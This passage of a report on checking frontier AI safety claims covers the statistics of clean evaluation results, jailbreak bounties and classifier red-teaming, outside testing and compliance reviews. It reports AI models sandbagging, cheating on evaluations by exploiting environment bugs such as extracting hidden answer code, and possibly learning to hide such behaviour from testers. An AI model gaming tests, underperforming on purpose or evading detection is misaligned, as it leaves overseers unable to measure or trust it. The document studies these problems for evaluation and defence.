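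For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals and underperformance. The transcripts came from partly trained versions as well as the final one. thezvi objects that this check works only if a model's visible reasoning shows that it is holding back. Anthropic's position, as he reports it, is that a model would be unlikely to underperform without ever mentioning it. That is plausible for a model that reasons at length in text, but less so if models learn to leave such mentions out of their reasoning.

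Forkast, a trade news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo Research's tests for underperformance but was completely wrong about what the test measured in about 70 percent of the samples. Such clumsy attempts are easier to notice, but a later model may be better at identifying what a test measures.

### What a clean result leaves open

A model can also pass by luck, because the testers ran too few trials. How much luck could explain is easy to work out. Let *p* be the model's true chance of success in one trial. The chance that it fails *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest true rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

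*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 trials this gives about 9.5 percent, and for 300 trials about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation. The confidence level means that if the true rate were above 9.5 percent, fewer than one in twenty series of 30 trials would have zero occurrences.

The table's last column gives the chance of at least one success in ten more attempts, if the true success rate is as high as the result allows.

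| Trials without a success | Highest true success rate left open | Chance of a success in ten more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

A team can truthfully report that a model failed all 30 attempts at a dangerous task even though a patient user may still have a better than even chance of success within ten tries. Whether that matters depends on the task. Someone looking for a flaw in software can try again with little effort and knows at once when an attack has worked, whereas someone following faulty laboratory instructions may lose weeks on each attempt and may not be able to tell what went wrong.

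For a threshold decision, the company should choose the success rate it can tolerate before it runs the test, because that rate determines how many trials it needs. To rule out a rate of 5 percent, it needs 59 trials without a success. If the model succeeds once, the company needs 93 trials in total, with no other success. If the policy requires only that the model "passed", the company can run ten trials, report no successes and treat as safe a model that succeeds one time in four. Where a test is too expensive to repeat often enough, the company can say only that it has not ruled the capability out, as OpenAI said of Astra.

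The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty runs on each of ten tasks make 300 runs, but if a missing file makes one task impossible, all 30 runs on that task will fail. The formula accounts only for chance. It gives the highest success rate under the conditions of the test, so if the testers left out a useful tool, 3,000 clean trials would only give a more precise estimate of how the model performs without that tool.

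### A second team that argues the score is too low

The easiest check on these errors is to assign other people in the company to argue that the model can do more than the evaluators found. In 2024, Anthropic's board received comments from the company's Alignment Stress Testing team on possible under-elicitation of Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic also summarised the comments in its report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce.

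Anthropic described these comments as "reflections". A warning that a score might be too low gives directors a reason for caution, but not a better score. The check is stronger if the stress-testing team can rerun the tests. If the evaluators report a success rate of 10 percent and the stress-testing team reaches 35 percent after a week with better tools, the company should use 35 percent in its decision, and directors have grounds to doubt the evaluators' other scores. If the stress-testing team works hard and can't raise the score, the original result becomes more credible. To judge how hard the team worked, a reviewer needs a record of the hours, computing power and techniques it used.

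A second team inside the company has the same employer and release schedule as the first, and usually uses the same tasks. It is well placed to find a poor prompt but less likely to question an assumption that everyone in the company makes, such as one about what an attacker would try.

### Outside testing before release

An outside organisation can repeat a company's test exactly, which catches mistakes in running and scoring it but reproduces any fault in the tasks. It can also use its own tasks, so that the two results don't depend on the same material. METR mostly uses its own tasks. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of them on work in partnership with developers. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it free access to models.

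METR's tasks were still hard enough to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when METR tested it in November 2025. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a wide range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement.

Seven months later, this method broke down. METR (2026) began the same kind of measurement on GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

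| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Each way of handling the cheating has a bias. Counting it as failure probably understates ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did, although finding a way into the test's hidden files is a skill that matters in cybersecurity. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR had few long tasks to begin with. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or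 longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

If a safety policy had set a threshold at 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been under it by METR's standard method and over it by the other two. Anyone who could pick the scoring rule after seeing the results could have picked the outcome. METR rightly set its rule beforehand and published the alternatives as well. Under the standard rule alone, the model would have scored 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out.

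METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but an outside evaluation is only partly a check on a company's numbers when its main conclusion depends on them. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

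METR found the cheating reassuring in one respect. The model misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI detected incidents inside the company and told METR about them, which suggests that it would also have noticed something worse. But METR added that it could become more worried if later models showed far less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result from the next model could therefore mean either better behaviour or better hiding, and METR says that no traditional test before release can settle which, because the evidence is inside the company's systems.

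The evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 had similar limits. METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. METR had access to the model for ten business days through an API, the interface software developers use, and gave the model five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition in AI research and development, and another tested conceptual argument. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text. METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

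Anthropic wrote in the system card that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing was "consistent with this determination". Being consistent with the determination is only modest support for it. Five tasks can show something about how useful a model would be to researchers, but they are poor evidence of how fast a company's research has been moving. Assessing that pace requires information about the company's training records, its unreleased models and how its staff work.

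METR had access to such material in a longer investigation that it published six weeks later. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quotes its main findings. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

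The September and November findings do not strictly contradict each other. An acceleration of 1.9 times, only partly due to AI, can fall short of a doubling caused by AI, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. But readers of the system card could easily have taken the outside testing as confirmation that the threshold was some way off. It would have been more informative if Anthropic had said what result from METR's five tasks would have counted against its determination.

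### Reviewing the method before the result

Outsiders can also review the test before anyone knows the score. Agreeing on a fair test is easier then, because nobody knows which choices will help the model pass. OpenAI arranged such a review for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. It planned to fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to learn whether an attacker could bring it up to the High threshold. METR and other reviewers received a draft of the method, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on an older model, o4-mini.

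OpenAI set the bounds. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, relate to elicitation or to additional tests, and be feasible within 14 business days. Anything that would have taken two months was out of scope however important it was. METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 of them as highly urgent:

| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the robustness of ProtocolQA | Corrected the test and reran all models |
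| Fine-tune on biology data closer to ProtocolQA | Added synthetic protocols with deliberate errors |
| Plot scores against computing effort for the biology and cyber tests | Published such plots for one evaluation |
| State what computing power, expertise and data a low-resource attacker would have | Defined this in the published study |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse |
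| Give clear criteria for High capability, and justify the use of ProtocolQA | Explained the use of ProtocolQA; did not publish the criteria |

ProtocolQA received so much attention because it was the only one of four biology evaluations in which an earlier model, o3, had not beaten the expert baseline. A fault in this test could therefore have affected whether OpenAI classified a model as High.

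OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's tally adds up to 8: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional evaluations, and one of three requests for information, but not the one suggestion on mitigations. METR was generous in places, since it counted the plots as done although OpenAI had supplied them for only one evaluation. Even so, the review changed the experiment before the experiment could influence a release, which a critique of the published study could not have done. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* reports that the fine-tuned model remained less capable than o3, a model METR describes as close to the High threshold.

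The missing criteria are the most serious gap. OpenAI first said that it decides whether a model is High through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it disclosed neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them. Pre-registration is meant to stop people from changing a threshold after they have seen the score, and outsiders can confirm that no one did so only if someone independent holds a dated copy. As a compromise, METR proposed that companies that need to revise their thresholds when new tests appear share the current ones with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation that uses them. A reviewer could then check in a few minutes whether a model had crossed a threshold.

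### Planting a known answer

Even when a second team or an outside evaluator agrees with the original result, both evaluations may have missed the same thing. Researchers can measure how often evaluators miss something by giving them models whose abilities are already known.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, with staff from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models and a set of tests. It trained some of the models to score below their ability on at least one test and left the others honest. A "blue team" of similar size then had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests. Each underperforming model had to be able to score at least ten percentage points higher than it did. The red team could also give any model odd but harmless habits to arouse suspicion. An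 earlier auditing game by Marks and colleagues inspired the study but did not use honest models to provoke false alarms.

To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of at least 90 percent to every underperformer and no more than 50 percent to any honest model, and support its accusations with evidence that a referee could follow. The researchers ran two games:

- **Practice game, with simple models.** The blue team had 40 person-hours to read transcripts and vary the prompts. This mostly worked, but it missed one of the two underperformers.
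- **Final game, with harder models.** In 160 person-hours, now also using measurements of the models' internal activity, the blue team classified one model of five correctly. It missed one of two underperformers and accused all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it found the underperformer it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

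The final result was slightly worse than random guessing would have achieved on average. The researchers rightly decline to calculate detection rates from ten models and a single blue team. Models deliberately trained to fool evaluators may also be harder to catch than any that would arise by accident. In particular, these models did not reason in writing about holding back, so their transcripts contained less evidence than those of a model that does. The false alarms still show a risk of relying on transcripts, because the blue team mistook harmless oddities for signs of deception.

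Training was much better at recovering hidden ability than at identifying which models were hiding it. When the researchers trained each underperformer on a single correct demonstration of the task, its full performance returned every time. Some honest models also improved, which is why the method produced false accusations. This hardly matters for a threshold decision, because the company needs to know what the model can do and can use the higher score whether the model was holding back or had misunderstood the format. One example is also too little to teach a model much biology, so any improvement is more likely to be recovered ability than new knowledge. The researchers caution, however, that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that deliberately underperform without having been trained to, and that they used only tests with clear correct answers.

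A developer could run a smaller version of this exercise before an important evaluation. It could secretly include a model that it knows to be above the threshold, or break one task on purpose, and see whether the evaluators report it. It would need to do this many times to get a reliable detection rate, because a team that finds all ten planted faults could still be missing as many as one in four such faults in general.

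## Validating safeguards and security with outside experts and public challenges

Once a company finds that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or cannot rule it out, the case for releasing the model depends on its safeguards. To prevent misuse, developers mostly rely on training the model to refuse and on classifiers, smaller models that read a conversation and block dangerous content. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these defences, and researchers call it universal if it works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need reliable, detailed help with many steps.

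### What a company has to show

A tester can do little with the claim that a model has "strong protection against biological misuse". UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first turn the wording of their policy into a requirement that names the attackers they have in mind and the assumptions they make. A testable requirement might read as follows, with arbitrary figures:

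> A person with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology, using any public route to the model and spending up to 100 hours, will not get detailed answers to more than half of a fixed list of dangerous questions.

The company then has to show that the safeguard works in the running product. In the bounty programme that Sharma and colleagues ran, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until they traced it to a software fault. The classifier had flagged the answer, but the system kept sending text afterwards, up to roughly a hundred words of it. Testers should therefore attack the whole product, and staff can check the safeguard daily by sending a harmless request that they have set the filter to block.

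The safeguard also has to cover every route to the model, such as the company's own app, its API, cloud resellers and any service that lets customers fine-tune the model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes large gaps in this coverage. Companies did not put their best safeguards on all their systems, and fine-tuning services and interfaces without some of the filters opened further weaknesses. Some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. With open-weight models, users can switch the filters off and the developer cannot patch a weakness after release. A reviewer should ask for a list of routes, with the safeguards and a test result for each.

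No company can credibly claim that its safeguards are unbreakable, because UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. A company can show how much effort it takes to break its safeguards. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours to develop a new attack on the second. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. It also notes that a model that complies may still not give accurate information that a novice could use.

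### From a claim to a retest

Anthropic has documented its cycle of testing, fixing and retesting in unusual detail. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four successive versions of the company's classifiers that guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Paid outside testers tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. An automated grader compared each answer with one from an unguarded model and counted it as harmful if it earned at least half as many points. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was classed as a "high-risk vulnerability", and one that succeeded on all eight was classed as universal.

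The first version, with separate filters for questions and answers, had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. Anthropic replaced it with a filter that judges each answer together with the question, and had testers attack it. The new filter did better but cost 50% more to run, so the engineers looked for cheaper designs and tested each of them.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks among them |
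|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cheaper, two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Testers found too few vulnerabilities to establish that the production version is the most robust of the four, as Cunningham and colleagues say it is. If it had been as weak as the first version, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. The rounds also used different models behind the filters, and from the third round on they differed in the questions and bounty rules. The evidence is firmer for the three later versions combined, in which testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first version's rate. The redesign therefore probably helped, but the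 ranking of the later versions could easily be due to chance.

A test plan also needs a limit on false alarms, because a filter that blocked everything would pass any test of this kind. Anthropic ran the production version on real traffic for a month and found that it flagged 0.05 percent of requests, compared with 0.38 percent for the early 2025 system.

With results on both sides, somebody still has to decide whether the safeguard is good enough. UK AISI wants developers to write out their reasoning from the evidence to that decision, have outsiders critique it, and publish a version with sensitive parts removed. Its paper *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of such an argument.

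### Government institutes, private testers and the public

The company can give this work to a government institute or a specialist firm, or open it to the public. Some specialists also test without being hired. The table compares one case of each kind. The government case involves UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| | Government institutes | Private specialist | Public challenge |
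|---|---|---|---|
| **Case** | UK AISI and CAISI test Anthropic's classifiers, 2024–25 | FAR.AI tests four companies' models, July 2026 | Anthropic invites the public to break its classifiers, February 2025 |
| **Participants** | Not stated | Not stated; an automated toolkit generated the attacks | 339 |
| **Effort** | About a year of repeated tests; hours not stated | Several hundred thousand prompts | About 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats |
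| **Breaks** | Several universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses | Hundreds of jailbreaks in the two weakest models, no universal one in the two strongest | Four people passed all eight levels, one with a clearly universal jailbreak |
| **Company's response** | Patches and one redesign | FAR.AI reported none at launch | No changes during the test; Anthropic promised to use the findings in later versions |

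The government teams had by far the best access. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they received versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, descriptions of the safeguards and their known weaknesses, and the classifiers' live scores. They tested prototypes before release and continued testing afterwards. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic decided that a patch would not be enough and restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. Government testers also have knowledge of weapons and intelligence that few companies have.

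However, the public learns little from this arrangement. Anthropic did not say how many weaknesses remained open or how long the repairs took. UK AISI reports "dozens of vulnerabilities" from its biosecurity testing with Anthropic and OpenAI but does not break them down by company. When the two companies described the collaboration in September 2025, both UK AISI and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, referred readers to the companies' blog posts. Readers therefore have to rely mostly on the companies to learn what the agencies found.

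UK AISI has since extended this kind of testing to the monitors that frontier AI companies use internally as safeguards. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking these monitors and described the problems that remain open.

FAR.AI's test lets readers compare companies' safeguards, which the government work does not. A developer usually compares a new model's safeguards with those of its own previous model, so its reports cannot show which company's safeguards are stronger. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applies the same attacks to every model and estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested cost $58, and finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro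 cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one, if it exists, would cost more than $14,000.

These prices are for a low-effort attacker with one toolkit. FAR.AI found that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by ten for some models, and FAR.AI kept some attacks out of the test. It calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A low price is therefore much stronger evidence that safeguards are weak than a high price is that they are strong. Cunningham and colleagues also thank FAR.AI for testing versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic may therefore have had a chance to fix what FAR.AI's testers tend to find, and FAR.AI has a working relationship with a company it ranks. Neither makes the result wrong, but an independent ranking should disclose such ties next to the scores. Replacing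 the tester would also be difficult, since the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations can do rigorous and secure work of this kind.

Anthropic's public challenge is the best documented of the three cases. The company put its classifiers online for a week with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). On the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. No one passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a clear universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

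The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions in a laboratory to find out. Anthropic also made no changes to the classifiers during the week, when it would normally investigate users who keep triggering them and fix the weaknesses those users find. But the challenge lasted only a week, and a capable attacker who finds a way past the classifiers has no reason to submit it if it is worth more than the prize. The grader also refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, and 10 percent on one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26 percent of all submissions, and it regraded the two participants who had stopped one level short.

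### What 3,000 hours without a break can support

Before the public challenge, Anthropic had run a private bounty on a prototype of the classifiers. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding one. This result only gives an upper bound on how often such testers would succeed.

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is then e^(−*rT*). As with clean trials in a capability evaluation, setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate left open at 95 percent confidence:

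*r* = ln(20) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

With 3,000 hours, *r* is about one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a single attacker who spends 100 hours would have about a 10 percent chance of success. If fifty attackers each spent 100 hours, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

The number of hours is itself uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from usage logs and arrived at 4,720, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 per 1,000 hours. The same arithmetic can be applied to the later tests:

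| Test | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | Highest rate left open, per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty, prototype | 3,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Public challenge, 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Bounty on the production version, reported in 2026 | 1,736 | 0 | 1.7 |

The newest system may well be the strongest, but testers spent less time on it, so its clean result supports a weaker claim than the first bounty's did. The success in the public challenge doesn't contradict the earlier clean result, because at a rate of one universal jailbreak every 3,700 hours, testers would find none in 3,000 hours nearly half the time.

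All these ceilings apply only to testers with the same skill, tools and incentives. No one in the bounty on the two-stage filter found a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore understated what an expert could do against that filter.

The formula also treats all hours as interchangeable. Participants in the first bounty spent an average of between 16 and 26 hours each, depending on which estimate of the total is used. In the later tests, the testers who found universal jailbreaks reported taking an average of 27 hours to beat the separate filters and 100 hours to beat the combined one. If a universal jailbreak usually takes that long to develop, two hundred people who each give up after a weekend may never find one that ten people could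 find in the same total number of hours. A company that reports tester-hours should also report how those hours were divided among testers and how long the most persistent ones worked.

Automation makes hours of human work an even less useful measure of the effort needed to break a safeguard. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool is limited by money and by the number of queries the company allows before closing the account. Claims about effort should therefore be stated in dollars or queries, as FAR.AI's is in dollars.

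### Keeping the result current

A safeguard test applies only to the versions of the filters and model it was run on. UK AISI found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how hard it is to trick. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. A new model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that its filter does not.

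The easiest way to guard against backsliding is a regression test, in which staff try every known jailbreak on each new version. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and also ran new automated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, and the classifiers behind the model may stop some of the requests it didn't refuse. But the percentage is an average over a stored collection, and an attacker needs only one working method, which they can reuse. Knowing whether any of the failures came from a universal jailbreak would be more useful for a release decision.

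Stored attacks also can't reveal new weaknesses, so somebody has to keep looking for them. UK AISI has been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May 2025, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this as ongoing work not tied to one launch. A safety policy could go further and list the events that require a retest, such as a new model, a changed filter, a new way of offering the model to customers or a newly published attack. An internal auditor could then compare the dates of those events with the dates of the tests.

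### Security against theft

All the safeguards described so far become irrelevant if someone steals the model's weights, because a thief can run the model without any filters. Eleven of the twelve safety policies that METR compared in December 2025 include measures to protect the weights. These measures need separate treatment because the company can't publish much about them. A detailed account of the defences would help a thief plan, and the company can't hold a public contest to steal the real weights. Theft is also harder to undo than a classifier failure. If a classifier lets harmful answers through, the company can fix it within days and limit the loss to the answers already released, but it can't recall stolen weights.

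What it can publish is an attestation, a signed statement in which a qualified outsider says what they examined and what they concluded. This is one way to keep Anthropic's 2024 promise of validation by disinterested experts. An expert is disinterested if neither their fee nor their future work depends on a favourable answer. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirming a company's evidence and testing its claims with methods of one's own. For security, both are possible behind closed doors, and an attestation should make clear which the expert did. An invented example:

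> From 2 to 27 March we examined the systems that hold the weights of Model X, including the research clusters. We interviewed the staff who run them, read the access logs, and spent ten days trying, without success, to copy a decoy file from an ordinary employee's account. We did not test suppliers or physical sites. The company paid a fixed fee, agreed before the work began.

A thief would learn almost nothing useful from this, but a customer or regulator would learn what sort of attacker the company has held off, for how long, and which areas nobody examined. They would learn much less from a statement that the experts "found the company's security to be robust", which would also go beyond what the experts could know.

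A SOC 2 report, common among software companies, gives an accounting firm's opinion on whether a company's security controls meet a general set of criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A certificate under the international standard ISO 27001 confirms that a company has an organised system for managing information security. Both are worth having, since many thefts begin with an old account left open or an unpatched flaw. But neither shows that the company could stop a foreign intelligence service or a bribed engineer. The company also chooses which systems the examination covers. A certificate for the product that customers use may leave out the research cluster where staff keep the weights of an unreleased model, so the scope is the first thing to check.

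Anthropic and OpenAI have both let CAISI look for security flaws in their systems. At OpenAI, CAISI's work led to the discovery of two new vulnerabilities. CyberScoop reports that a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems an OpenAI agent was using and to impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers considered the flaws "useless" to an attacker because of the company's other protections, until researchers showed that they could be exploited. These flaws were in a product, and Anthropic's published results concern its classifiers, so neither case directly shows whether a thief could copy the weights. But a document review would probably repeat this kind of mistake, because a reviewer who read OpenAI's list of known flaws would have seen both marked harmless, with a plausible reason for each. For weight security, the company should therefore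 let at least some of the outsiders attempt a break-in, even if the public only sees a paragraph about the outcome.

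## Commissioning a third-party review of compliance

A compliance review can cover a company's whole safety policy, including the parts that a security attestation leaves out. Customers and governments have more reason to rely on a review by an outsider than on the company's own internal audit.

Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance on third-party reviews of compliance with an AI safety policy, so they wrote their own. Their guidance covers who should do the review, what the reviewer should see, how to judge compliance, what to publish, how to respond to a bad finding, and when to review.

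### Who reviews

The paper rates six kinds of firm on five criteria. The ratings are the authors' own judgements.

| | Knowledge of frontier AI | Risk management | Experience of compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
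| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long checked whether companies follow rules, but they might not notice that a team had tested a model with a poor prompt. Evaluation firms such as METR or Apollo Research probably would notice, but they had never done a compliance review when the paper appeared. Law firms are good at interviews, and legal privilege can keep their findings confidential, though this benefits the company more than the public.

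Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies with the budget hire an accounting firm, which brings in an evaluation firm as a subcontractor. Separate contracts or a consortium make it less clear who is responsible for the conclusion.

The drawback of this pairing is that the paper also advises against reviewers who sell the company other services, including model evaluations, and the few evaluation firms have often worked with the developers they would help review. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it would still be reviewing a process it had taken part in. The Abu Dhabi technology company G42 wrote its safety policy with METR and SaferAI, another non-profit, so neither would be an obvious choice to review it. A lead firm could reduce the problem by asking the subcontractor to advise only on models and procedures it had not worked on.

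### What the reviewer sees and how to judge it

Suppose a policy requires a full biology test before each release. Board minutes might record that management told the directors the test was complete, and a reviewer who read only the minutes would conclude that the company had complied. An approval email might show who signed off the test and when. But in an interview, an engineer might explain that the team ran out of time and reused half the scores from an earlier version. The system log would then show which version the team tested and when. Homewood and colleagues call these four kinds of source structural, procedural, operational and technical.

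Giving a reviewer access to the more revealing sources can change what those sources contain, because staff who know that the reviewer will read their messages may move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

The reviewer must then decide what counts as compliance. The cheapest method is to grade each promise as the company wrote it, for example as compliant, partly compliant or non-compliant. Outsiders can easily follow the result, but the grade for a vague promise depends on how the reviewer reads it. The reviewer should also be free to report that compliance with a clause can't be determined. That would probably be the finding for OpenAI's promise to use outside testers when it deems this warranted.

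Alternatively, the company can turn its promises into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can check. For example, it might promise to keep a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe) accurate after release. The controls might include two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of the threats it covers, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls under each objective and notes any deviations. The company can draw much of the material for its controls from a register of obligations. However, good controls are expensive to write, and rigid ones can make it harder to respond to a new risk.

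Homewood and colleagues also consider grading the maturity of each process on a five-level scale, from improvised to continuously improved, but think this probably goes beyond a compliance review. Such grades could also mislead, because a company may have a well-developed testing process and still have skipped it before its most important release.

### What happens after the review

A company can keep the review secret, announce only that it took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its plans for fixing problems. Staff and managers may be more open in a secret review because they do not fear bad publicity. In nuclear power, reviews by the operators' international association are confidential, although a plant may disclose that it had one. But outsiders get no assurance from a secret review and very little from an announcement. If the company publishes a summary, the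 reviewer should write it so that the company cannot leave out unfavorable findings.

After a bad finding, the company can carry on as before, or it can delay actions such as training or releasing a new model until it complies either in key areas or everywhere. Homewood and colleagues recommend choosing both the actions and the key areas before the review, when nobody knows which team will fail. However, they would let the company act only on the findings it agrees with. A company about to launch a product has a reason to disagree, so a better rule would send disputed findings to the board.

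Reviews can take place whenever the company chooses, at fixed intervals, or be triggered by events such as a planned release or a serious incident. A company that chooses the date can wait until its records look good. Fixed dates prevent this, but staff may behave better than usual as the date approaches. Staff may also do this before a pre-release review, but that is when the company most wants them to be careful. A pre-release review may, however, delay the launch.

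Homewood and colleagues combine the options into three approaches, which a company can mix:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer** | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| **Sources** | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| **Assessment** | Policy text as written | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
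| **Disclosure** | Public statement that a review took place | Result public; summary shared privately with key stakeholders | Summary public; details shared privately with key stakeholders |
| **Response to a bad finding** | No delays | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until a broader set of key areas complies |
| **Timing** | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

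They think that leading developers could manage either of the first two approaches in a first review. The minimalist version may be a useful rehearsal, but it provides little assurance. An accounting firm would read organisation charts and minutes at a time that suited the company. The public would learn only that the review had taken place, and might assume that the company had passed.

### Leaks, money and false comfort

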